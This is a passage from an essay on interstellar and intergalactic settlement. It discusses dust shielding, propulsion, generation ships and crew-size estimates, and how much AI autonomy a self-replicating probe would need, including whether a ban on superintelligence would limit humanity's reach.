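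It remains unclear whether a good enough shield is possible. Sandberg mentioned an informal, unpublished analysis suggesting that it is, if engineers can build structures atom by atom. *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) is more doubtful. A magnetic system could deflect interstellar gas, but stopping dust grains might require a thick, massive block. Above 30% of light speed, these grains would strike each square metre more than 100 times a second. The problem looks manageable at lower speeds. *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) estimates that at 10% of light speed, dust would wear away about 5 kilograms of shield per square metre over six light-years. It also revives a 1970s idea of sending a cloud of fine particles ahead of the craft to break up larger grains.

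Galaxies are up to a few million times dustier than the space between them. Sandberg estimated that a fast, unshielded craft could safely travel about 3,000 light-years inside a galaxy, or less in the dustiest regions. A craft leaving the Milky Way could first climb out of the dusty disc, which is about that thick, and then accelerate. But nobody has measured how common the larger, dangerous grains are, and Sandberg ranked that question as the highest priority on his list.

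*Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) explains that radiation left over from the Big Bang also limits speed in principle. Sandberg finds that this radiation becomes a serious problem only much closer to light speed than any craft considered here would travel.

### Rocket efficiency

If the exhaust were half as fast, the ratio of launch mass to payload would be squared. The 30-gram payload would then need a craft of about 6 million tonnes instead of 14, and the swarm would take about three centuries instead of six hours to power all the launches, which is still negligible on a cosmic scale. With the 500-tonne payload, the time would rise from 11,400 years to about 5 billion, roughly as long as the Sun has left. Sandberg conceded to Muehlhauser that critics should challenge these assumptions, either by finding limits on efficiency or by showing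 that a light payload is not credible.

A better engine helps just as much. In 2018 Sandberg used a fusion exhaust speed of 11.9% of light speed instead of 8.43%, which would shrink the 14-tonne craft to about 300 kilograms. No working engine has demonstrated either exhaust speed.

Fuel must also last the whole voyage. Half of any tritium decays within about 12 years, so a fusion craft would have to make tritium on arrival or use a stable fuel such as deuterium with helium-3. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, which is long enough for travel within the Milky Way, but on a voyage of several billion years most of it would decay before the craft needed to brake. The 2013 calculation does not account for this decay, though Sandberg listed long-lasting energy stores among the open questions a year later.

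A craft might be able to brake with a magnetic sail instead of fuel. The sail is a superconducting loop whose magnetic field pushes against the thin gas near the destination. Sandberg cites a calculation by Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin that such a sail could slow a craft from 99% of light speed to ordinary planetary speeds in about two centuries. If it worked, it would remove most of the problem of carrying rocket fuel, though the sail would still need a power source that lasted the journey.

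### Propulsion work in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent effort to reach another star is Breakthrough Starshot, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016. Lasers on the ground with a combined power of 100 gigawatts would push a sail a few metres wide, carrying about a gram of equipment, at 40,000 times Earth's gravity. The sail would reach 20% of light speed in ten minutes and fly past the nearest star system about 20 years later, unable to stop or build anything there. A 15-tonne fusion craft at 80% of light speed would have roughly 500 million times as much kinetic energy.

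Even this modest version has stalled. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reported that the project was on hold and that most of the promised $100 million had never appeared. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, Benford (2026), a former leader of the sail team, disputes that the project failed. He says it paused in 2024 after meeting the goals of its first phase, which he estimates cost $25 million. But he also rates the results at level 2 of 9 on the usual technology readiness scale and says that experiments still have to confirm them. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, Benford (2026) writes that the laser array would be about 100,000 times beyond the present state of the art in size and power, and that lasers would have to become hundreds of times cheaper.

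Work on the sails has continued. *Скорость света на 20%* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a prototype film of molybdenum disulfide and aluminium oxide that weighs less than a gram per square metre, reflects over half of the laser light and absorbs less than 4%. Starshot's target was about a tenth of a gram per square metre, and absorbing 4% of a 100-gigawatt beam would put 4 gigawatts of heat into the sail, so the material still needs to be much lighter and absorb much less light. In December 2025 a Cornell team released small sails from the International Space Station to test folding, deployment and radio contact, without a laser, according to Universe Today's *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*. Other researchers are studying what a swarm of gram-sized sails could photograph at Proxima Centauri, according to a summary by Norman (2026) in *Science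 from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System*.

The Space Review's *Making a new case for space nuclear power* reports that DARPA, the US military's research agency, has ended DRACO, a project with NASA to fly a nuclear thermal engine. Such engines expel hydrogen at about 9 kilometres a second, but the fission rocket in the 2013 design needs an exhaust more than a thousand times faster.

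A decade of little funding is weak evidence about what a civilization could do in ten thousand years, but it makes it hard to believe Armstrong and Sandberg's claim that intergalactic settlement is "not far beyond our current capabilities today".

### Which requirements concern intelligence?

| Requirement | What the design calls for | What someone or something has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Sunlight from a Dyson swarm, fuel for braking | Very little, once the equipment exists |
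| Materials | Iron, nuclear fuel or antimatter, shields | Where to mine, and what to do if an element is scarce |
| Manufacturing | Factories that build factories, and craft by the million | How to keep every step running without human labour |
| Decision-making | Navigation, landing, repair, starting again at the destination | Almost everything, with no timely help from Earth |

Superintelligence would not increase the Sun's output or change the rocket equation. It might find a better engine, but a civilization that found the same engine more slowly could send the same craft just as far.

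It is less clear whether tool AI could handle the manufacturing. Most of the work on Mercury is repetitive, and a machine can make mirrors without understanding their purpose. But something has to detect refinery failures and arrange repairs, and the work would quickly become too much for any human workforce. In the last four years, the machines would be removing more than a trillion tonnes of material a second. People could set the aims and approve the designs, but they could not supervise individual machines.

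Nobody can help the probe at its destination, so it has to pick an asteroid, find ore there and adapt its plans to what it finds. Storing instructions is easy, since memory as dense as DNA would hold about 10²¹ bits per gram, but no set of instructions covers every asteroid. How much intelligence the probe needs depends partly on how much variety its designers can anticipate.

Inventing these machines also requires intelligence. That work happens before launch, so it could take a million years without putting many galaxies out of reach.

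## Could people settle the stars in crewed ships?

On a crewed ship, people would make the decisions that a probe has to make alone. This route therefore relies least on AI, and all three versions of a ban would permit it. Armstrong and Sandberg count a ship carrying couples and a factory as a self-replicating probe. The factory builds another ship, and the couples have children. Armstrong and Sandberg set the idea aside because such a ship would be heavy, could not accelerate hard and would have many social problems. How serious these drawbacks are depends on how far the ship has to go.

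### Hart's argument

The classic case for crewed settlement comes from an argument about aliens. Hart (1975) argued in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* that if other civilizations existed in the galaxy, some would have settled it long ago, including Earth. Since no aliens live here, there are probably none in the galaxy. The Hart–Tipler conjecture now links Hart's name with self-replicating machines, but his argument does not need them. He mentions robots with a stock of frozen zygotes (fertilized eggs) once, as a "highly speculative" option. He thought ships on which several generations live and die would make "the fewest demands on future scientific advances".

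He estimated the fuel for a ship travelling at 10% of light speed:

- At that speed, the ship's energy of motion equals 0.5% of its mass.
- Fusing hydrogen into helium turns 0.7% of the fuel's mass into energy, and Hart assumes that a third of this drives the ship.
- Each tonne of ship therefore needs 2.14 tonnes of fuel to get up to speed, so ship and fuel together weigh 3.14 tonnes.
- Slowing down multiplies the total by 3.14 again, so the ship sets off with about nine times its own weight in fuel.

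This is cruder than the rocket equation, but with Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion engine the equation gives nearly the same answer, about ten times.

Hart then imagined expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, whose colonies would send out expeditions of their own. Without pauses between voyages, the expeditions would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would double that time. At 1% of light speed, the crossing would take 13 million years, which is still short on a cosmic scale.

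Hart is less convincing on the dangers to the crew. He dismissed cosmic rays and weightlessness by pointing to the success of Apollo and Skylab, but the longest Skylab mission lasted 84 days. Someone confident that aliens are common could also take their absence from Earth as evidence that settling the galaxy is harder than Hart thought.

### World ships

A generation ship is one whose passengers have descendants during the voyage. The largest kind is a world ship, which *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) defines as carrying more than 100,000 people at less than 10% of light speed. Nearly all designs assume fusion engines. In Discover's *It Could Take Over 17,000 Years for Humans to Travel*, the astronomer Ashok Kumar says the best chemical rocket would take 17,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and would need a mass of fuel equal to that of the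 galaxy.

| Design | People | Mass, in tonnes | Speed | Time to Proxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked rotating rings | 100,000 | 10 million, plus fuel | 1% of light speed | 420 years |
| "Dry" world ship, smaller version | 250,000 | 200 billion, plus fuel | 0.5% | 840 years |
| "Wet" world ship, with an artificial sea | 250,000 | 2.2 trillion, plus fuel | 0.5% | 840 years |
| Chrysalis | About 1,000 | 2.4 billion in total | 1% | At least 400 years |

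The masses differ so much mainly because the designers had different ideas of a tolerable place to live. The ring ship is as crowded as a suburb and needs 100 tonnes per person, while the smaller dry ship is modelled on thinly populated countryside and needs 800,000 tonnes per person.

Chrysalis won Project Hyperion, a competition run in 2024 and 2025 by the Initiative for Interstellar Studies (i4is), a British non-profit. According to i4is' *Project Hyperion* (2025), 50 teams competed for a total of $10,000 in prizes. Each team had to include an architectural designer, an engineer and a social scientist. They were asked to design a habitat for 500 to 1,500 people on a 250-year voyage, with gravity from rotation, life support and a way of passing on knowledge. Davies notes in *Project Hyperion Competition Results* (2025) that the competition focused on the ship and its inhabitants instead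 of propulsion.

Universe Today's *The Winners of the Project Hyperion Generation Ship Competition have been Announced!* describes the winning ship as a cylinder 58 kilometres long that would accelerate for a year at a tenth of Earth's gravity. That would bring it to about 10% of light speed and to Proxima in less than 50 years, which conflicts with the reported voyage of 400 years. Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025) gives a target of 1% of light speed, which does match 400 years, but adds that one might as well say 4,000 or 40,000 years, because nobody has a practical way to propel such a ship. The jury praised the design's coherence and detail but thought its cultural systems needed more work. These criteria were fair for a design contest, but they do not test whether the ship would survive the voyage.

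At 1% of light speed, Chrysalis would have as much kinetic energy as the world now uses in about 18,000 years. The Sun gives off that much in three hundredths of a second, so a civilization with even part of a Dyson swarm would have little trouble supplying it.

Hein and colleagues estimate that a world ship would cost about 10¹⁶ dollars. For a society to build one with 1% of a year's output, that output would have to be about 10,000 times today's, which would take some 460 years of growth at 2% a year. They expect that nobody will be able to afford one before 2300, and perhaps not before 3000. Growth might stop long before then, but if it doesn't, a longtermist loses almost nothing from such a short delay.

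They also expect cheaper ships, such as those carrying sleeping passengers, frozen embryos or emulated brains, to make world ships obsolete by then. A ban on digital minds would rule out the emulated brains, and limits on AI might delay the embryo ships, so world ships could stay relevant for longer.

### How many people have to board?

Estimates of the smallest viable crew run from under a hundred to over 40,000. The anthropologist John Moore made one of the first, 150 to 180 people for a 200-year voyage, as *HERITAGE* (2017) recounts. Another anthropologist, Cameron Smith, thought this far too low. In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), he calculated that 14,000 to 44,000 founders would remain in good health over five generations, or about 150 years, and recommended 40,000. His figures are meant to ensure that at least 10,000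 people, a typical size for a human breeding population, arrive despite inbreeding, lost genetic diversity and at least one severe catastrophe. He also set 10,000 as the absolute minimum at departure, and says in Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) that this many people could survive "even a bad disease sweep".

In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) calculated a minimum crew of 98 for a far longer voyage of 6,300 years, the time it would take to reach Proxima at the speed of NASA's Parker Solar Probe. Their program, also called HERITAGE, tracks every passenger. For each year, it randomly determines who dies, pairs men and women of the permitted age, and checks whether they are fertile and not too closely related. In year 2500 of the simulated voyage, a plague strikes 30% of the crew.

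In these simulations, the rules about births mattered more than the size of the starting crew. When women could have two children on average, and only between the ages of 35 and 40, a crew of 150 died out a tenth of the way to Proxima. Even a crew of 14,000 was extinct by about year 1300 of the voyage, because two children per woman is too few once some people are infertile or die young. Marin and Beluffi then made the birth limit depend on how full the ship was. Women could have three children on average while it was less than 90% full, and nobody could conceive above that level. With this rule and a wider age range, 98 founders were enough for every simulated voyage to succeed. A crew of 25 couples died out in about half the simulations if the program forbade all inbreeding.

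The two estimates differ mainly because the researchers asked different questions. Smith wanted a population with ordinary human diversity to arrive even after a disaster, while Marin and Beluffi looked for the smallest crew that could survive the voyage under rules designed to save it. Their program also leaves out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift (the random loss of gene variants, which is fastest in small groups), and Smith's calculation is largely about these effects. Marin and Beluffi therefore call 98 a lower limit. They also ran each case only a hundred times, so a crew that never failed in the simulation could still have a real failure rate of a few percent.

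Smith and Marin co-wrote Hein's review, which proposes about eight villages of 500 to 1,000 people on each ship. People could marry between villages in normal times, and the villages could isolate themselves during an epidemic. A crew could also carry frozen embryos as a reserve of genetic diversity. This would weaken the genetic argument for a large crew, but not the argument that a large crew is more likely to survive a disaster.

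The disagreement matters less than it seems for whether a ship is possible. Even 44,000 people, at the ring ship's 100 tonnes per person, would need a ship of 4.4 million tonnes, about a five-hundredth of the mass of Chrysalis.

### Air, food and spare parts

Nobody has kept people alive in a sealed ecology for much longer than a year. Centauri Dreams lists the main attempts. The Soviet BIOS experiments lasted up to 180 days, Biosphere 2 in the United States had serious problems with carbon dioxide and food, and China's Yuegong-1 ran for about a year, though it may not have been fully closed. Chrysalis would have to last 400 times as long with no outside help. Another Centauri Dreams article criticized Project Hyperion for having no biologists among its judges and not requiring any on the teams, even though everything depends on life support.

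However, a ship does not have to leave until its ecology works. Hein and colleagues suggest proving the technology in free-floating colonies within the solar system. Such a colony could orbit the Sun for a thousand years before anyone fitted engines to it. The crew could not live on dried food, because its vitamins would decay, but HERITAGE simulations suggest that a farm of 0.45 square kilometres could feed 500 people on a mixed diet, with fruit and vegetables grown in mist instead of soil.

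Hein and colleagues worry more about machinery than about farming. For a 99.99% chance that the ship keeps working, three components would have to be replaced or repaired every second, or nearly 40 billion over 400 years. Even an 85% chance would require one every 20 seconds. They conclude that the crew could not keep up and that the ship would need an automated maintenance system with advanced AI.

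So even this route relies on capable machines, but they could be narrow ones. The maintenance system would work on a ship whose designers know every part, and the crew could deal with faults it did not recognise. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) classes maintenance as a current or near-term use of AI in space, and self-replication as a more distant one. According to Project Hyperion's *Design Competition Results 2025* (2025), the Chrysalis team goes further and wants humans, robots and AI agents to share in decisions. A ban on general agents might forbid this, and people would then presumably have to make the decisions themselves.

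### Gravity and radiation

No woman has carried a pregnancy in space, and nobody knows whether a child could develop normally without Earth's gravity. A ship can avoid the problem by spinning. Chrysalis would turn once every 110 seconds to imitate Earth's gravity at its outer edge, and the 500-metre rings of the runner-up, WFP Extreme, would turn once every 32 seconds.

Low gravity could be a problem again on arrival if the settlers chose a small planet, but people who had lived in a rotating habitat for centuries could build another from asteroids. They would not need an Earth-like planet, so they could settle around many more stars, including ones like Proxima, whose flares may make the surface of its known planet uninhabitable.

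Radiation is a constant danger, and the main protection is mass. Shielding makes up more than 90% of the ring ship's mass before fuel. Hein and colleagues suggest using the braking fuel as a shield, since deuterium absorbs radiation well, but the engines would burn it in the last years of the voyage. Some Hyperion teams instead put their habitats inside hollowed-out asteroids. The jury rated one of these designs the best protected of any entry, though it questioned whether the third-placed ship's thin asteroid shell was feasible. More mass requires more fuel or a lower speed, so radiation makes the ship slower and more expensive but probably doesn't make the voyage impossible.

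### Life on board

Engineers can test hardware close to home, but it is harder to test how a society would behave when nobody can leave. The Chrysalis team proposes that three or four generations first live in sealed biospheres in Antarctica, so that the organizers can select suitable people and build a strong group identity. Centauri Dreams finds this almost totalitarian and doubts that many people would spend their lives in Antarctica so that a descendant could get a place on the ship. One reader, a naval veteran, commented that he would have mutinied on the spot if told to stay on his ship for life. The smallest crews would need the strictest control. A crew of 98 is sufficient under rules that let the ship's authorities decide when couples may have children and who is too closely related. If one generation refused to follow those rules, the voyage could end.

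Hein and colleagues think most passengers would be born on board and live ordinary small-town lives, without feeling like a crew on a mission. The early farming villages in their survey averaged about 1,100 people, and many societies of this kind lasted for thousands of years. But those villages traded with their neighbours, and an unhappy villager could leave. Broadcasts from Earth would keep the passengers in touch with a wider culture, as another Centauri Dreams reader pointed out, but nobody could leave the ship to join it.

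A settlement programme can also survive the loss of some ships. If ten ships each had an even chance of success and their failures were independent, all ten would fail about one time in a thousand. That might be good enough for the species, but each person aboard would be taking a terrible risk.

Most of those people would never have agreed to go, because only the first passengers choose the voyage. Over 400 years, about a dozen generations would be born on a ship that cannot turn back, and the plan would depend on their working and having children. One can reply that nobody chooses where to be born, and that parents on Earth also take children to remote or dangerous places. That reply has some force if life on board is good, but it doesn't justify pressuring people to have children or giving them no way to leave. A larger ship could keep running with more people who wanted no part in the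 plan. The objection would be weaker still if the passengers' families had already lived in space habitats for generations, because a child born after departure would then lose much less.

Many people might still conclude that such voyages are wrong, but that would prevent settlement only if every group capable of leaving held this view in every period. Hart made the same argument in reply to the idea that aliens prefer to stay at home.

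### How far could crews get?

The last column below shows how much heavier the ship is at launch than on arrival if it uses Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion engine both to speed up and to slow down.

| Speed | To Proxima | Across most of the Milky Way | To Andromeda | Launch mass ÷ arrival mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | 420 years | 6.5 million years | 250 million years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 42 years | 650,000 years | 25 million years | 11 |
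| 50% | 8.4 years | 130,000 years | 5 million years | 460,000 |

High speeds are much harder for people than for probes. Passengers could not stand much more than Earth's gravity, let alone the acceleration of a coilgun built for probes. To bring a ship to half the speed of light at one Earth gravity, a fixed launcher would have to be about 0.15 light-years long. The ship would instead need to carry the fuel to both speed up and slow down, or ride a beam for about seven months. With fuel on board, the ring ship would weigh 4.6 trillion tonnes at launch.

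Within the Milky Way none of this matters much, because crews can travel slowly from star to star and restock at each one. But Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away. Even at half light speed, the voyage would take five million years, more than ten times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed and about 800 times as long as the voyage in Marin and Beluffi's simulation. If the ship lost a millionth of its air and other materials each year, it would arrive with less than 1% of them. At the same rate, a ship on a 400-year voyage would lose only 0.04%. The passengers would also evolve, and their descendants might no longer be recognisably human.

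A crew that stays awake could therefore probably reach only the Milky Way and perhaps some of its small satellite galaxies. Andromeda may merge with the Milky Way over many billions of years, and short voyages could then reach its stars too. But the Local Group contains only about three of the roughly four billion bright galaxies that a fast probe could reach.

Crews might be able to go further in stages. Hein and colleagues suggest that planets without a star could serve as fuelling stops, but such stops are scarce between galaxies, and the nearest large galaxies outside the Local Group are around ten million light-years away. If people could cross gaps of that size at 10% of light speed, hundreds of thousands of galaxies would come within range, though each crossing would take about 100 million years.

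Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an intergalactic voyage is just a longer interstellar one if the contents of the craft stay inert. Sleeping passengers might meet that condition, but only if their metabolism stopped completely. With the drugs Hart suggested, which slow the metabolism a hundredfold, they would still age 50,000 years on the way to Andromeda. According to Hein and colleagues, nobody has yet achieved complete metabolic stasis for as long as an hour.

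Radioactive potassium in the body limits how long passengers could stay frozen. It delivers a dose of roughly 0.2 millisieverts a year, and a frozen body can't repair the damage as a living one does. Over five million years, the dose would add up to well over a hundred times the lethal amount. Shielding would not help, since the source is inside the passenger. Doctors at the destination would have to repair the damage cell by cell, which nobody knows how to do.

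Frozen embryos look more promising. They weigh almost nothing, need no life support on the way, and are so small that most of the radiation from their own atoms escapes. On a voyage of a few centuries, a small living crew could look after them and raise the children. A ship to another galaxy, such as Andromeda, would in effect be an automated probe carrying embryos. With no living crew, machines would have to steer the ship, repair it for millions of years, stop it, build somewhere to live and then raise the children.

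## How intelligent must a self-replicating probe be?

Machines would therefore have to make the decisions on arrival in nearly all of the cosmic endowment. If only a superintelligence could make them, a permanent ban on superintelligence would confine humanity to the Milky Way and perhaps a few neighbouring galaxies. Engineers have proposed self-replicating machines ranging from a pre-programmed factory to a spacecraft carrying human minds. Most would be much less intelligent than a superintelligence, but nobody has built any of these machines, and their designers disagree about how much a machine could do without general intelligence.

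### Von Neumann's constructor

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the record of a 1980 summer study, retells his argument. He imagined a machine with an arm and a memory tape, surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. The machine follows the tape, picking up a part, checking whether it is the one it needs, throwing it back if not, and joining the right parts together, all "without really understanding what it is doing".

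An old objection holds that such a machine is impossible. To copy itself it would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's answer was to use the same instructions in two ways. A builder carries them out, and a copier duplicates them without interpreting them. Hein and Baxter write this in symbols, roughly as follows, where I is the instructions, A the copier and B the builder:

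- I + A → a new copy of I
- I + B → a new A and a new B

Together the two steps produce a second complete machine. The instructions describe only A and B, not themselves, which avoids an infinite regress. Living cells work similarly. They use their DNA as instructions for making proteins, but copy it without interpreting it.

Von Neumann proved that an abstract machine can copy itself by following instructions, using a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states. Self-replication therefore doesn't logically require any intelligence beyond the ability to follow instructions. Unlike his machine, though, a physical probe has to make its own parts out of rock.

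### What a probe has to do

Three kinds of control could run a probe. A fixed program repeats the same steps. With adaptive control, as Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe it in their account of NASA's design, the probe monitors an operation and corrects it as it happens. With open-ended design, the probe invents parts or processes that nobody supplied. The table matches each kind of control to a probe's tasks. These matches are judgements, and most are untested.

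| Task | What normally suffices | What might call for open-ended design |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep in flight | Fixed program, adaptive control for faults | A fault that no spare part can fix |
| Arrival | Adaptive control | A star system very unlike what telescopes showed |
| Prospecting | Adaptive control | Ores missing from the probe's records |
| Mining | Adaptive control | Ground that defeats every tool on board |
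| Refining | Adaptive control | A scarce element that needs a substitute |
| Making computer chips | Fixed program, with very precise adaptive control | Defects with no known cause |
| Assembly | Fixed program, adaptive control for fit | Parts that someone or something has redesigned |
| Copying the instructions | Fixed program | Nothing, if the probe checks each copy |
| Relaunch | Adaptive control to build the launcher, fixed program to fire it | Too little of a material that the launcher needs |

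A probe needs to do open-ended design only when it meets conditions its designers didn't foresee. On Earth, people handle such cases. Freitas and Zachary describe a 1970s Japanese plan for a factory in which ten people would do the work of about 750. Those ten would handle whatever the machines couldn't, so replacing them would be much harder than replacing the rest of the workforce. A probe has no such people, so it has to handle these cases itself.

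### Closure

Closure is the engineering term for the share of its own parts that a system can make. A lunar factory with 99% closure could import the rest from Earth, but an interstellar probe has no supplier. At 99% closure, a 500-tonne probe would need five tonnes of parts brought from home for every copy, and replication would stop when those parts ran out. Probes therefore need full closure to keep replicating indefinitely.

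In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a probe that they estimate could replicate only about 70% of its mass, mostly structures and mechanical components. It would weigh under 100 kilograms, scoop up asteroid material with a robotic arm, mix metal powder with a binder and print parts from the paste. It would bring its chips, sensors, solar cells and wiring from Earth, because printers that make electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms and are hard to copy. People on Earth would still handle some of the navigation. Asteroids contain too little uranium to fuel a reactor easily, so the probe would depend on sunlight and could not leave the solar system.

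Closure also affects how intelligent a probe should be. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that a self-replicating machine should use common minerals rather than exotic materials, and that closure favours "simplicity over sophistication". He thinks a lunar system could reach full physical closure if it also had material from asteroids. His argument concerns materials and power, but it seems to apply even more strongly to computers, because chips are among the hardest parts to make and a more intelligent probe probably needs more or better ones.

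A human-level AI could make a probe very heavy or hard to copy, so designers would have good reason to use a less intelligent one if it sufficed. Hein and Baxter assume that a human-level AI needs as much computation as simulating a brain, about 10²⁰ operations a second. With the technology they expect in the 2050s, that would take 40 tonnes of computers and another 220 tonnes of solar cells, radiators and other equipment. If computing kept improving at the same rate, the payload could shrink to about a kilogram by 2090, but the probe would then have to reproduce extremely advanced chips at its destination.

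### What the designers assumed

NASA's lunar factory would grow from a 100-tonne "seed". Robots would melt soil into paving slabs and dig up more as raw material. The factory would extract the useful elements, turn them into parts and assemble the parts into machines. NASA described the factory as remotely controlled and reprogrammable, so that people on Earth could improve each new version. Freitas and Zachary concentrated on a fully autonomous version because it was the harder technical problem. NASA's *Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, which covers all the missions in the study, lists "learning and hypothesis formation" among the most urgent needs, so even in 1980 engineers did not expect fixed programs to be enough for everything.

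Freitas's interstellar probe, a 500-tonne design that would take 500 years to copy itself, is harder to classify. Armstrong and Sandberg say that it needs only "basic AI" and that Freitas detailed every stage of replication. Hein and Baxter reply that he gave no details of the AI, and Borgue and Hein add that he offered no concrete system architecture. In their view, running such a large set of mines and factories would take something like artificial general intelligence. The word "basic" is therefore weak evidence, because nobody has specified the software it refers to.

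Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues propose the most gradual plan in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016). They would land as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. The first machines would build cruder and heavier ones from poor local alloys, and later generations would improve until the industry could make everything it used. At first, people on Earth would operate the robots, working with a virtual copy of each one to cope with the signal's round-trip delay of about 2.5 seconds. The delay to the asteroid belt would be too long for this method, so the robots would have to become more autonomous as the industry spread.

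Metzger and colleagues measure that autonomy on a scale devised by the roboticist Hans Moravec. An insect-level robot gives pre-programmed responses to its sensors. A lizard-level robot recognises what objects are for, and a mouse-level one learns from success and failure. A monkey-level robot has a model of the world that includes other agents and their intentions, and a human-level one can reason abstractly and handle unexpected situations.

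| Stage of industry | Control | AI level | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | People operate the robots | Insect | Complete machines from Earth |
| Generations 2 to 3 | People operate the robots, with trials of autonomy | Lizard | Simple parts made locally, chips from Earth |
| Generations 4 to 5 | Robots act under supervision | Mouse | The Moon begins to make its own chips |
| Generation 6 | Robots are almost fully autonomous | Monkey | Everything made locally |
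| Later, across the solar system | Robots are autonomous | Human | Factories in many places |

They say mouse-level robots are enough to complete the lunar industry, though their own table assigns monkey-level robots to the sixth and last generation they model. They call for human-level intelligence in a crew of robots building a laboratory on Pluto, hours away from human help. By that reasoning, a probe at another star would need it too. But unlike the robots building a one-off laboratory on Pluto, a probe has to build something its designers have already built and tested many times.

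Metzger and colleagues also reject a self-contained replicator. They prefer a network in which one laboratory might make chips for the whole Moon. A probe could use part of this approach by bringing enough chips for its first years and working up to full closure. It would have the knowledge for every stage from the start, so it would not need to rediscover how industry works.

The physicist Frank Tipler, of the Hart–Tipler conjecture, assumed that the probe would have human-level intelligence. According to Hein and Baxter, he argued that self-replication would make exploring the galaxy cheap, because a civilization would pay only for the first probe. He also considered uploading human minds and sending them on a fusion-powered ship like Daedalus, a British design from the 1970s. Such a probe would cope as well as a person, but this assumes that minds can be uploaded.

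### Explorers, Philosophers, Founders and Ambassadors

Hein and Baxter sort interstellar probes by what they are for. An Explorer carries out a planned science mission in a star system that telescopes have already studied, and can make spare parts. A Philosopher sets its own research programme, forms hypotheses and tests them. A Founder uses local resources on a large scale, for example to build a habitat for people. An Ambassador handles contact with alien intelligence. Their table of required capabilities, with similar rows combined, looks like this:

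| Capability | Explorer | Philosopher | Founder | Ambassador |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images and signal patterns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Devising and testing hypotheses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding and processing resources | No | No | Yes | No |
| Designing, constructing, and testing what it builds | No | No | Yes | No |
| Translation and conversation | No | No | No | Yes |

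The table does not quite match their descriptions. They say a Philosopher could build copies of itself, but the table lists mining and construction only for the Founder. They also want some Founders to raise children, but the table lists conversation only for the Ambassador. A probe that only copies itself doesn't fit any of the four types. It needs the Founder's industrial skills but might have little use for the Philosopher's science.

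Building a habitat would take more intelligence than building a copy of the probe, because people have to live in the habitat. The probe would have to adapt an entire ecosystem, including the microbes that humans depend on, to local conditions, and a mistake could kill everyone inside. Hein and Baxter say this would challenge human engineers, and that terraforming a planet would be even harder because nobody can predict how such a complex system will behave. They expect a probe to need a broad range of abilities at or above the human level for such work.

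Raising children is a different kind of problem. Hein and Baxter discuss a proposal to use androids with expert software and a good command of language as surrogate parents. They doubt that anyone knows enough about what children get from other people to replace it. Deaf children in Nicaragua invented a sign language in the 1970s, which suggests that some culture can arise without much teaching. But those children lived among adults, and Hein and Baxter cite the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall, who expected that children raised without adults would develop pathologically and die out, a prediction nobody could ethically test.

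These tasks matter because a probe that only copied itself would create nothing that most longtermists value. Someone or something with a life worth living has to exist at the destination. However, the first probe does not have to create those lives itself, because it could build industry and wait for people to arrive or send designs.

### Does a probe that acts alone need superintelligence?

Because of the signal delay, a self-replicating probe has to choose its own actions, which makes it an agent and rules out tool AI in the strict sense. Hein and Baxter define "agent" more narrowly, requiring that a system also adapt to its surroundings and pursue its own agenda, and their Explorer does not meet that definition. A probe that adjusts its mining and refining to local rock is more clearly an agent.

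This doesn't mean the probe must be superintelligent, since it could find nickel without being able to follow a conversation. Hein and Baxter conclude that most interstellar missions would not need general intelligence, because sufficiently capable narrow AI could in principle do their specific tasks. They make an exception for missions like the Founder's if these turn out to depend on general abilities.

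The measure of intelligence they borrow from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel helps to show why. It adds up how well a system does across many environments and goals:

Π = sum of ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(μ, g)

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V(μ, g) is how well the system can expect to achieve the goal there. A superintelligence would have a high V across an enormous range of goals and environments. A probe needs a high V only for a short list of goals, in environments it can partly choose, since it can try another asteroid if one is too difficult.

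Hein and Baxter assume, without deriving it, that an Explorer's score falls towards zero as its surroundings become less like the solar system. How much this matters depends on how different other star systems are from ours. They formed from the same elements under the same physical laws, so their asteroids probably have a lot in common with ours, though nobody has yet mined one to check.

Sandberg told Muehlhauser that "even lower order intelligence might be adequate" for mining and engineering in space. He pointed out that many animals build elaborate structures and find their way through complex environments without much general intelligence. These animals show that a builder need not understand its work as an engineer would. But each evolved to fit its habitat over millions of years, and none of them smelts metal or makes chips. Sandberg listed the AI needs of space industry among the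 questions that still required study.

Engineers would have to adapt a probe to its environment, as evolution did for animals. They could test it on asteroids, in simulations, and in the outer solar system, where signal delays make it hard for people to intervene. Even ten thousand years of testing would lose almost none of the endowment, so the probe could go through far more trial and error than any machine in history.

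### When conditions are not as expected

Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, is less optimistic than Sandberg. He suggests that exploring a star system or building with local resources might be "AI-complete", meaning that it would require human-level AI. For example, a scarce element might force the probe to redesign its engine, which could require a different fuel and a different factory. But he also points out that image recognition was thought to be AI-complete until narrow systems mastered it.

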